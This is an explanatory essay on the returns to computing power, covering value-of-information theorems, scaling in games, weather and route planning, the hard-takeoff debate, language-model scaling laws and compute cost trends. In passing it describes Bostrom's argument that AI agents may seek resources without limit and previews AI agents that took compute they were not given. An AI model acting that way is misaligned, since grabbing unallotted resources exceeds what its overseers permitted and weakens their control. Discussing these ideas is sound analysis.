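# Does more computing power always help, and what limits how far computing can grow?

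## What the question asks and how to reason about it

Computing power, or compute, is the capacity to carry out calculations. Like energy and land, it is a resource that costs money and has many uses. An agent, meaning anything that chooses actions to reach goals (a person, a company, an AI system), can use compute to find better answers, carry out its plans, or run programs it values for their own sake, such as simulated minds.

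Whether an agent gains from ever more compute depends on whether more compute gives better results, whether better results are worth more to the agent, and how much the next unit of compute costs. Knowing one of these tells us very little about the others. A chess program may play better with every doubling of its compute, but its owner gains nothing if he already wins every game. A farmer may badly want a better forecast for next month when no affordable amount of compute would provide one.

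The value of a result depends on what the agent wants. Decision theorists describe this with a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. When the agent is unsure what will happen, it multiplies each number by the probability of that outcome, adds up the products for each action, and picks the action with the highest total, called its expected utility. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that probabilities and a utility function can represent any agent whose preferences meet a few coherence conditions (summarized in Torsell 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). These conditions don't restrict what the agent's goals are. A goal may be satiable, so that its value levels off as resources grow, or linear, so that twice the resources are always worth twice as much.

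For most agents, compute is an instrumental goal, meaning they want it because it helps them reach another goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, a philosophical paper on the goals of advanced AI, Bostrom (2012) argued that agents with very different final goals would share several instrumental ones, including better thinking and more resources, and that a wide range of final goals could give an agent reason to acquire resources without limit. He also described agents that would prefer less intelligence. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own, and thinking takes time and storage. He gave the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a rock to settle on, then attaches itself and digests part of its brain.

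### Units and large numbers

AI compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. The total number of FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures speed. A processor that does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁷ seconds, a little under four months, does 10²² FLOP in total.

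The raised number counts the zeros, so 10¹⁵ is a 1 with fifteen zeros after it. Multiplying two such numbers means adding the raised numbers, and dividing means subtracting them. Each increase of one in the raised number is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude. The notation makes enormous gaps look modest, since 10⁵⁰ is 10²⁵ times as large as 10²⁵, not twice as large. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, mention a type of chess program that would eventually find the right move but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. If a move should take one second, that program would take more than 10³² times the present age of the universe, which is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds.

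Better algorithms can substitute for more machines. If a programmer finds a method that reaches the same result in half the operations, the same chips can do twice as much useful work. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Physical laws limit how many operations a machine can perform, but effective compute can keep growing after physical compute reaches that limit, as long as algorithms keep improving.

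### When another unit is worth its price

The marginal value of compute is what one more unit is worth to the agent, given its goal and what it already has. The marginal cost is what the agent gives up to get that unit. A rational agent adds compute only as long as the marginal value exceeds the marginal cost.

Diminishing returns, where each further unit adds less than the one before, eventually stop an agent from renting more compute only if the price stays fixed. Suppose an agent rents compute by the year in equal blocks. The first block is worth $64 a year to it, the second $32, the third $16, and the fourth $8, with each further block worth half the one before. At $10 a block, the agent rents three. If the price then halves every year, the agent rents one more block each year.

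| Year | Price of a block | Blocks rented | Value of the last block rented | Value of the next block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | 3 | $16 | $8 |
| 2 | $5.00 | 4 | $8 | $4 |
| 3 | $2.50 | 5 | $4 | $2 |
| 4 | $1.25 | 6 | $2 | $1 |

The agent adds a block every year as long as the price keeps halving, even though all the blocks together could never be worth more than $128 a year. Meanwhile, its annual bill falls from $30 to $7.50, so we can't conclude from the growth in its compute that it cares increasingly about compute. Bostrom made a similar point about resources in space, where falling costs could sustain expansion even as returns decline steeply.

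If the price fell more slowly, the agent would add blocks less often but would not stop. With the price dropping by a tenth each year, it would add a block every six or seven years. The agent would stop for good if a further block were worth nothing, which diminishing returns do not imply, or if the price had a floor. With a floor of ten cents, the agent would stop at ten blocks, since the eleventh would be worth about six cents. Physics might set such a floor, for instance through the Landauer limit, the least heat that a computer must release when it erases one bit.

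### What free information is worth

Much of what compute gives an agent is guidance for its decisions, and decision theory defines the value of that guidance exactly. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free information never lowers expected utility. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a bettor should prefer a probability based on more of the evidence to one based on less.

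Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* illustrates the theorem with a bet on the racehorse Red Rum. A bettor who thinks the horse has a 60% chance of winning can stake $1 to win $1, or not bet. Betting has an expected gain of 20 cents (60 cents minus 40 cents) and not betting has a gain of zero, so the bettor would bet. But the bettor can listen to a free tip before choosing. The tipster is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss, and the bettor would put the chance of a win at 80% after hearing "win" and 40% after hearing "loss". The next table gives the expected gain from each choice, already weighted by the one-half probability of each forecast.

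| Choice | Tip: win | Tip: loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet whatever the tip | +30 cents | −10 cents | +20 cents |
| Never bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Listen, then choose | +30 cents | 0 | +30 cents |

The tip is worth 10 cents, all of it from the bad bet that the bettor now avoids. Had the two forecasts moved the chance only to 65% and 55%, the bettor would have bet either way and the tip would have been worth nothing. It could not have been worth less than nothing, because a bettor who hears the tip can still do whatever seemed best without it. The general proof, as Torsell presents it, has the same structure. Write f(j, k) for the expected gain from action j when the message is k, weighted by the probability of that message. Then

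Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

On the left, the agent picks the best action separately for each message and adds up the results. On the right, it must use the same action for every message. The left side is strictly larger unless one action is best for every message.

Others had reached similar results before Good. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, left an unpublished proof that later appeared as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990), and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended Good's result to agents that learn from uncertain information. This extension matters for compute because many calculations yield only an estimate.

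The theorem has conditions that often fail in practice. The information must be free, and Ahmed and Salow stress that this rules out spending time or losing opportunities as well as paying money. The agent must not value or dislike knowing something for its own sake. A reader who would rather not learn how a detective story ends fails this condition. And finding out must not change the situation, for example by changing how others behave. Suppose the bookmaker can see who listens to the tipster and halves their winnings to 50 cents. After a favorable tip, the bet now has an expected gain of 20 cents, but that tip comes only half the time. Listening is therefore worth 10 cents on average, compared with 20 cents for betting without the tip, so the bettor does better to avoid the tipster.

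Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem can fail even when looking is free and changes nothing. In their example, an unmarked clock has a single hand that points in one of 60 directions, and a glance can narrow its position only to within one step on either side. The observer is offered two bets, one that the position is odd and one that it is even. Each costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 possible. Two of these are even, so the observer bets on even and loses. The same happens wherever the hand points. The example assumes that an observer can receive evidence without being able to tell exactly what it is, and philosophers disagree about whether this is possible. The problem is less of a concern for a machine that can read back a record of its own inputs.

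### What a computation is worth

A calculation only works out what follows from facts the agent already has. The ideal reasoner in Good's proof would know all of this from the start, but real agents do not, so they can learn something new by calculating. Good treated consulting one's own records as an observation, and in 1968 he proposed that a chess program choose which lines of play to examine by how much examining each one would improve its move.

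The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this idea into a general method. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, summarizes the relevant chapter of their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*. The agent starts with a default action, the one that looks best so far. The benefit of a computation is the utility of the action it would lead the agent to take, minus the utility of the default. Subtract the cost of the time it takes, and the remainder is the value of the computation:

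value of computation = expected improvement in the decision − cost of delay.

The agent keeps performing the available computation with the highest value until all the remaining ones have negative value, then acts. If a simulation of the horse race gave the same guidance as the tip, its benefit would be 10 cents. The simulation would be worth running if waiting for it cost the bettor 4 cents in worsening odds, but if waiting cost 12 cents, it would be better to bet at once. A calculation that could not change the choice has no benefit, so any delay makes it a loss.

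In practice the agent has to estimate the benefit in advance, which also takes computation. Russell and Subramanian point out that deciding what to think about is often harder than the original problem, so applying the rule in full is seldom useful and working systems rely on approximations. The most obvious approximation is to check whether the expected benefit of one more computation justifies running it. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) showed in *Selecting Computations* that this test tends to stop an agent too early, since it often takes several computations together to change a decision. The rule about marginal value needs the same caution, because a unit of compute that looks worthless by itself may be worth having as part of a larger increase.

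Hay and colleagues also proved a limit on how much an agent should think about one decision. If every computation costs the same amount, the expected number of computations cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by that cost. In the bet on Red Rum, knowing the winner in advance would raise the bettor's expected gain from 20 cents to 60, so perfect information is worth 40 cents. The bettor should therefore expect to perform at most 40 computations if each costs one cent, or 400 if each costs a tenth of a cent. The limit is finite as long as computation costs something, but it grows without bound as the cost approaches zero.

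That ceiling holds for a single decision with a fixed amount at stake. An agent that faces more decisions, or decisions with more at stake, can benefit from more compute. The theorem sets no ceiling for an agent that values the running programs themselves.

Chess programs, route planners, weather models and language models provide evidence on how much results improve with more computing power. Physics limits the supply of computing at scales ranging from a single chip and a one-kilogram computer to data centers on Earth, machines powered by the whole Sun, and a civilization that computes until the end of the universe. How much computing an agent would want depends on its goals. The test cases are a machine asked to make 32 paperclips, a civilization that runs minds on its computers, and AI agents that took computing they were not given.

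## More computing for chess, route planning and weather forecasts

### Checkers, a solved game

In checkers, more computing power eventually stops improving the result. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) presented a computer proof that the game is a draw if neither player makes a mistake. The paper's program can get at least a draw against any opponent, and no larger computer could guarantee a better result.

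Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, too many for the team to examine one by one, so they worked from both ends of the game. They computed the correct result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, 39 trillion in all, and searched forward from the opening until the lines of play reached those positions. The search could skip most positions because a player who wants to avoid losing needs only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves. It covered about 10¹⁴ positions, or one in every five million. Faster machines greatly shortened the work. Computing the results for positions with up to eight pieces took seven years, from 1989 to 1996, but only a month in 2001.

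Extra compute can still help in checkers, but only against an opponent that blunders. Game researchers call checkers weakly solved, meaning that a program can guarantee at least a draw from the starting position. The proof may not show how to win after a blunder, so more searching could turn some draws into wins.

Chess has between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions, roughly the square of the number in checkers, and Schaeffer and colleagues expected it to stay unsolved for a long time. As in checkers, no chess program can do better than perfect play, but programs can keep improving until they reach it.

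### Slow gains in chess and Hex

Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. A player rated d points above an opponent should score, on average, a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the points available in their games. That is about 67% for a gap of 120 Elo points and about 91% for a gap of 400.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how this rating depends on compute in Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero, a method for learning a game through self-play, and varied the network size, training length and board size, from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Jones saved 2,800 versions of these programs and rated them by having each play the others 1,024 times. Matches against MoHex, a program that plays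 perfectly on boards of these sizes, set the top of the scale.

The curve had the same shape on every board. With very little compute, the programs played no better than at random. Then their ratings rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, until they leveled off at perfect play. On the rising part of the curve, a program with twice its opponent's compute won about two games in three. Jones notes that the odds would be the same in a lottery where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins.

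Each row and column added to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven, so the 9 × 9 board needed roughly 100,000 times as much as the 3 × 3 board. An agent that no longer benefits from more compute on one task may therefore still benefit from it on a harder one. Jones also found that a program given ten times more training could play equally well with about fifteen times less searching during play. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar regularities in the games Connect Four and Pentago.

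The way chess programs search helps explain why their ratings climb slowly. If each position offers ten moves, looking four moves ahead means checking 10⁴ positions, and looking six moves ahead means checking 10⁶. Each extra move takes ten times as much computing as the last. If each extra move also adds about the same strength, the rating rises by a fixed amount every time computing power grows tenfold.

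In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) looked for this pattern in historical records from five fields. These were chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding (predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chain of building blocks) and oil exploration (modelling underground rock from the echoes of seismic waves). The next table gives their estimates for a tenfold increase in compute and what these imply for a doubling.

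| Field | Measure | Gain per tenfold increase | Gain per doubling | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 73 points | 31 |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 74 points | 104 |
| Weather, three days ahead | Average temperature error | 0.33 °F less | 0.10 °F less | 22 |
| Protein folding | Match to the true shape, 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 2.0 points | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Success rate of exploratory offshore wells | 43 percentage points | 13 percentage points | 33 |

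A player with a lead of 73 Elo points scores about 60% of the points in a match on average, so doubling the computing power helped less in chess than in Jones's Hex experiment.

Some of these estimates are much weaker than others. The one for protein folding is based on five programs, because almost none of the roughly 200 papers the team checked reported how much compute they used. The oil estimate comes from a single company. Thompson and colleagues had planned to study four, but dropped ExxonMobil and Total for lack of data and Chevron because its records looked unreliable. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so gains of 43 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute could not continue for long.

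A more general problem with historical data is that algorithms improved over the same decades as the machines. Thompson and colleagues calculate that compute explains 88% of the variation in chess ratings, but that figure includes the effect of any algorithmic progress that happened alongside the growth in compute. They also cite an estimate that a modern chess program running on a 1994 desktop computer could have matched Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. Jones's experiment avoids this problem because the algorithm stayed the same. For chess, the bias may be modest, since Deep Blue's engineers expected about 200 rating points from a tenfold increase in hardware speed alone.

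Whether the returns seem small depends on how we measure them. Each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same number of Elo points but takes ten times as much compute as the one before. But *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains that when Elo rises this way, playing strength grows as a power of compute. In chess, a tenfold increase adds 242 points, which multiplies the odds of winning by about four. In Hex, it adds 500 points and multiplies the odds by about 18, so the odds grow faster than the compute does.

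According to Thompson and colleagues, the cost of chess computers peaked when IBM was trying to beat Kasparov. It fell afterward, but the programs kept getting stronger.

### Weather forecasts and chaos

In 2017, the US weather agency's three-day temperature forecasts were off by 3.0 °F on average. More compute won't bring this error to zero, because weather is chaotic, and small errors in the description of today's weather grow until the forecast is useless. The rate of improvement in the table must therefore slow, since at that rate a billion times more compute would eliminate the error.

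While an error is small, it grows in proportion to its size, like a debt with compound interest. If the forecast starts with an error δ, the error after a time t is δe^(λt), where λ is the growth rate. Let Δ be the largest error at which the forecast is still useful. The forecast horizon T is the time the error takes to reach Δ, so δe^(λT) = Δ. Dividing both sides by δ and taking the natural logarithm gives

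T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Suppose errors double every two days, so λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. If a forecast starts with an error of 0.1 °F and stays useful until the error reaches 3.2 °F, the error can double five times, which gives a horizon of ten days. Halving the initial error to 0.05 °F extends the horizon by two days. Extending it from ten days to twenty would take five halvings, a 32-fold reduction from 0.1 °F to about 0.003 °F.

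How much compute a longer forecast needs depends on where the error comes from. Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes, and Thompson and colleagues report that halving the size of the boxes in all three dimensions takes eight times the compute. If the initial error shrank in proportion to the boxes, forecasting ten more days ahead would take 8⁵, or about 33,000, times as much. But part of the error comes from gaps between weather stations, balloons and satellites, which a faster computer can't fill. Forecasters also run the model many times from slightly different starting points to see how far the results spread, which can multiply the computing by 50 to 100. This may not let them forecast further ahead, but it helps people judge how far to trust a forecast.

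The formula puts no upper limit on the horizon, since a small enough initial error allows a forecast any number of days ahead. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that real weather may have such a limit. Errors in small features such as individual clouds grow much faster than errors in large storms, and they spread to the larger features. A finer model removes the errors at one scale but leaves those at the next smaller scale, which grow faster still. Each refinement therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first added two days, the second one day and the third half a day, with each later gain half the previous one, an endless series of refinements would add no more than four days in total.

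In Lorenz's model, forecasts could reach about an hour ahead for individual clouds, a few days for storm systems and a few weeks for the largest weather patterns. The argument holds only if the smallest motions of the air carry enough energy, so it makes a limit on how far ahead forecasts can reach plausible but doesn't prove that one exists. The records of Thompson and colleagues can't show whether there is such a limit, because they cover forecasts only three to seven days ahead. A tenfold increase in compute brought similar gains across that range.

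### Route planning and worst-case complexity

A route planner can have a complete map and still face too many possible routes to check them all. In the traveling salesman problem, the task is to find the shortest tour that visits every city on a list once and returns to the start. Ten cities allow 181,440 different tours, and twenty allow about 6 × 10¹⁶. A computer that checks a trillion tours per second could check all the tours of 20 cities in 17 hours. For 30 cities, it would need about ten times the age of the universe.

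Computer scientists measure this kind of difficulty by worst-case complexity, which is how fast the number of steps needed for the hardest case grows with the size of the problem. The traveling salesman problem can be solved by much better methods than trying every tour. With one from 1962, the work roughly doubles with each added city, so a thousand times more compute adds only about ten cities. Most computer scientists suspect, but have not proved, that no exact method can avoid explosive growth on the hardest maps. For other problems, the work grows more slowly. If it grows with the square of the problem's size (N²), a thousand times more compute can handle a problem about 32 times as large.

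### Naam and Gwern on greater intelligence

The science fiction writer Ramez Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, used this kind of growth to argue that AI systems would not rapidly make themselves far more intelligent. Some writers call that scenario a hard takeoff, in which an AI designs a smarter AI, which designs a still smarter one, with each step faster than the last. *the singularity is still closer than it appears* (Hertling, 2014) was an early rebuttal to Naam.

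Naam's main example was chemistry. Exact simulation is impractical for systems with more than a few electrons, and even the fastest approximate methods need four times the work for a system twice the size. If designing intelligence is equally hard, Naam wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. That successor could improve on itself by only 19%, and the gains would keep shrinking, so that together they would amount to one doubling. The arithmetic is sound, since each factor of improvement is the square root of the one before (2, then 1.41, 1.19, 1.09 and so on).

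But the ceiling in Naam's figures also depends on assuming that every AI has the same hardware and the same amount of time, and has to design its successor from scratch. Suppose instead that each AI can build on earlier work, that reaching level N takes N² units of work in total, and that an AI at level N does N units a year. Going from level 10 to level 11 takes 21 units, or just over two years. Going from level 100 to level 101 takes 201 units, which the more capable AI also finishes in about two years. Progress is then steady, with neither a takeoff nor a ceiling.

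This fits Naam's other main example, Intel, better than his own model does. Intel used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then helped to design the next generation. Each doubling took roughly the same time. That is strong evidence against the idea that such feedback must lead to runaway growth, but growth was still exponential for decades.

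In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern replied that complexity theory supports much weaker conclusions about the power of AI than Naam drew from it. Approximate answers are often good enough. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length, a difference of less than five kilometers on a 10,000-kilometer route. Approximation has since worked well for protein folding too, one of Naam's examples of a hard problem. A protein may have 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes, yet the program AlphaFold 2 scored about 92 out of 100 on the measure in the table above. Naam had warned that an approximate answer might be wrong, and how much this matters depends on the task. A slightly long delivery route wastes a little fuel, but a small flaw in the design of a new AI could make the whole design useless.

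Gwern's second reply is about constant factors, the differences in speed that complexity theory deliberately ignores. Two agents can face the same growth in difficulty while one runs a thousand times faster because of better code or specialized chips. An agent can also acquire more hardware, which Naam's calculation leaves out. This reply works well against Naam's N² example, where an agent that is a thousand times faster can solve problems 32 times as large. It is much weaker for problems where the work doubles with every added city, because the same speed advantage lets the agent handle only ten more cities.

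The third reply is that an agent that can solve only slightly larger problems than its rival may still win almost every contest. Gwern compares the chess program Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016, with Magnus Carlsen, whose rating peaked at 2882. The gap implies that Komodo would score 94% in single games and, if we ignore draws, win about 99.8% of five-game matches. At the rate that Thompson and colleagues found, this gap of 476 points corresponds to about a hundred times more compute. If each position offered ten moves, that much extra compute would let a plain search look just two moves further ahead.

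Outside such contests, the size of the gain matters more. Gwern cites shipping companies, whose profits are only a few percent of their revenue. If a company spends $97 to earn $100, better routes that cut its costs by 1% would raise its profit by about a third. Eliminating a remaining inefficiency of 0.0474% would raise its profit by about 1.5%, which might be less than the computing costs.

In an online discussion, Gwern extended these replies to chaotic systems, arguing that an agent that can't predict an unstable process may be able to control it instead. For example, a fruit grower doesn't need to forecast next month's frost if the crop is in a heated greenhouse. Another participant suggested that humans can't do hard tasks either. Gwern answered that this doesn't refute Naam, who could still argue that AI systems can't solve harder problems than humans can and so are no more powerful.

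Naam is right that hard problems can make each further improvement require far more resources, and that smarter designers don't guarantee a takeoff. Gwern is also right that the largest problem an agent can solve exactly is a poor measure of what it can achieve. Neither shows how hard it is to design greater intelligence. Naam offered N² only as an analogy, and complexity theory can't supply the true figure without a precise definition of the problem.

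## More computing for language models

More direct evidence comes from language models, whose developers have measured how results improve with compute. A language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. During training, the model repeatedly guesses the next token, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers inside the model, to improve the guesses.

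### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

Researchers score the guesses by their loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better. At a loss of 3, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 5%, compared with about 22% at a loss of 1.5.

Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls as a power of the model's size, of the amount of training data and of the compute. For compute, the formula is

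L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.05,

where C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. Halving the loss takes a factor k for which k^0.05 = 2, so k = 2²⁰, or about a million. Developers could live with such slow returns because the curve was regular, and from a few cheap trial runs they could estimate what an expensive one would achieve.

The formula can't hold forever, because it implies that the loss eventually reaches zero. People can finish most sentences in several ways, so even an ideal model would sometimes guess wrong. Later researchers therefore added a floor:

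L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α).

Here L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, which *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) identifies with the unpredictability of natural text. A and α are constants that researchers fit to the data. If L∞ is 1.5 and a model has a loss of 2.5, more compute can shrink only the excess of 1.0, so no amount of it will halve the loss to 1.25. The factor of a million therefore applies only to the 2020 formula and its range of data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes such laws as local empirical models, since different experiments give different slopes.

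In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues worked out how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text. Their formula, which *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) summarizes, depends on the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the error that would remain however large the model and its training text were. The second term is the error from the model's limited size, and the third is the error from limited text. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, so 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens require about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. With the same compute, a model twice as large could be trained on only half as much text. Hoffmann's team concluded that parameters and text should grow together, so that a hundred times more compute is used for ten times more of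 each. Their model, Chinchilla, outperformed larger models that had been trained on too little text.

### Training by practice and thinking before answering

Predicting text is now only part of training. In later stages, developers have models practice tasks such as programming and mathematics, and reinforce whatever led to success. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues write in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026, since revised) that these stages have begun to use as much compute as text prediction, or more. The 2020 and 2022 formulas do not cover these stages, and developers have published few scaling laws that do.

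Models can also use more compute while they answer. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it replies, and it can work longer on a harder question. Jones found that extra training could replace some of the search a program does when playing the board game Hex, and language models allow a similar trade between training and the compute used to answer.

The research organization Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that this score has risen by roughly the same amount with every tenfold increase in training compute, over many orders of magnitude. The paper's figures imply a rise of about 15 points each time. Cunningham and colleagues warn that data on training compute since 2024 are scarce, so the pattern is less certain for the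 newest models.

### Altman's claims about intelligence and value

In February 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published *Three Observations*, an essay on the economics of AI. He claimed that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. He also claimed that the social and economic value of steadily rising intelligence grows faster than exponentially, and concluded that he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. OpenAI depends on such investment, so Altman had an interest in the conclusion.

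One unit of intelligence here means the gain from a tenfold increase in resources. If each unit doubles the value, a company that raises its spending from $1 billion to $1 trillion spends a thousand times as much for eight times the value. The value would have to rise tenfold with each unit to keep up with the cost. If the value grows faster than exponentially, the multiplier itself keeps rising, perhaps from 2 to 4 to 8 to 16. Once it passes ten, each further tenfold increase in spending raises the value more than tenfold.

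Intelligence has no natural unit, which makes the two claims hard to test separately. On Epoch's index, capability rises with the logarithm of compute. Cunningham and colleagues also use a rescaled version, e raised to the power of the index, on which capability rises as compute to the power of 6.5. Both scales describe the same data, just as a steady gain in Elo points is also a rapid gain in the odds of winning. Whatever the scale, we can still ask how economic value changes as resources grow.

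So far, the evidence for Altman's claim about value is thin. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI's measured contribution to economic output remains small compared with its measured capabilities. In a survey they cite of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. AI companies' revenue has grown much faster, roughly tripling each year. But if resources grow at a steady exponential rate and intelligence is their logarithm, Altman's claim implies that the growth rate of value should keep rising, whereas revenue that triples every year has a constant growth rate.

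Neither measure alone is a fair test. Revenue leaves out what users gain beyond the price they pay, and Cunningham and colleagues cite research that puts this gain well above the companies' revenue. The executives were describing years when most firms had weaker models and little practice with them. The figures do not refute Altman, but investors who count on faster-than-exponential value are relying on a forecast.

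### How small gains in accuracy compound

One reason that value might outrun test scores is that many useful jobs consist of a long chain of steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculated how far a model gets before it makes a mistake. If it completes each step correctly with probability p, it completes H steps in a row with probability p^H. Setting this equal to a desired chance of success s and taking logarithms gives

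H = ln s / ln p.

A model that is 99% accurate per step has an even chance of finishing 69 steps without an error, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% increases the number of steps to 693.

| Accuracy per step | Errors per 10,000 steps | Steps at a 50% chance of success | Steps at a 99% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 1 | 6,931 | 100 |

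A test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point from the first row to the second, but the model can now do jobs ten times as long. The last column matters when failure has serious consequences. A model with a 50% chance of finishing a 693-step job has a 99% chance of finishing a job only if it is no longer than ten steps.

Even with compounding, the returns to compute can be small. The number of steps a model can complete is inversely proportional to its error rate, so jobs ten times as long require an error rate one-tenth as high. If errors fell with compute as slowly as the loss does in the 2020 formula, doubling the length of the jobs would take a million times the compute. The calculation shows that percentage scores can hide large gains, but experiments are needed to find out how much compute those gains require.

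The formula also assumes that every step has the same chance of error, whatever happened before, and that a single error ruins the job. Sinha and colleagues checked the first assumption with a simple task. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors.

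The error rate rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a record that contained a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the record contained, the worse the model did on turn 100. They call this effect self-conditioning. A model that has learned to continue text in the most likely way tends to continue a series of errors with more errors. Larger models did better with long records but not with faulty ones.

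If a model's error rate rises during a job, it can finish only much shorter jobs. Suppose it errs 0.1% of the time on the first step, 0.2% on the second, 0.3% on the third and so on. Its chance of making no errors falls below one half at step 37, compared with step 693 at a constant 0.1%. But a model that corrects nine out of ten of its errors gets ten times further than the formula predicts. Errors may also cluster in a few jobs that the model misunderstands from the start, in which case it can finish other jobs of almost any length.

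Spending extra compute on reasoning made a large difference. The Qwen3 models no longer showed self-conditioning when they could reason before each answer. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could complete in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 completed at most six. With reasoning, GPT-5 completed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Taking the majority of several answers from a model helped only slightly. These 2025 models were tested on an artificial task with one right way to proceed, so the numbers do not carry over to office work or research, but they do show that the benefit of extra compute depends on how a model uses it.

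### What more money bought on open mathematics problems

In September 2026, Epoch AI published a test of compute on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or popularized and that were still open in August (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*). Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours, without human help or internet access.

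A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, for $218 and $247. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none. Because OpenAI had not yet announced Astra's prices, the team had calculated its costs at too low a rate, and attempts that reached the limit actually cost $545 to $572. The extra spending led to only one more solution, for $405, and Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score.

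Astra then tried again with larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, it solved five conjectures at a total cost of more than $220,000, compared with two for about $20,000 in the benchmark run. Of the 63 conjectures still unsolved, 56 had received between two and five complete attempts each, 172 in all. By contrast, one conjecture was solved in all six attempts, for as little as $47.

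These figures suggest steeply diminishing returns, but they don't reliably measure the rate, because the team chose the extra attempts unsystematically and spent some of the money solving the same problems again. The results do show that repeated attempts help mainly on problems the model has some chance of solving. If a model has a one-in-three chance on each attempt and the attempts are independent, three attempts give it about a 70% chance of solving the problem, whereas extra attempts don't help a model that has no chance.

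The number of solved conjectures on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page had risen to 17 by October 29, many of them solved by proofs in an OpenAI release of more than 700. The page includes solutions from anyone, with or without AI, and gives no costs for those from outside Epoch, so readers can't tell from it whether better models, more compute or human work caused the increase.

### Cheaper performance and a more expensive frontier

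A problem that costs too much today may be affordable next year. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given level of language-model performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year. The decline was almost 32-fold for high-performing models and only 1.7-fold for the weakest. Altman had claimed a tenfold decline every 12 months, the top of their overall range. If the trend held for mathematics, an attempt that costs $300 now would cost $30 to $60 in a year.

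The best available performance has not become cheaper in the same way. Gundlach and colleagues found that reaching it keeps requiring more spending, and that part of the apparent progress on some tests comes from using more expensive models. An agent's demand for compute therefore depends heavily on whether it has rivals. A buyer with a fixed task can wait and pay less, but a buyer who needs the best model must pay more, for instance to defend a computer network against an attacker who also has that model.

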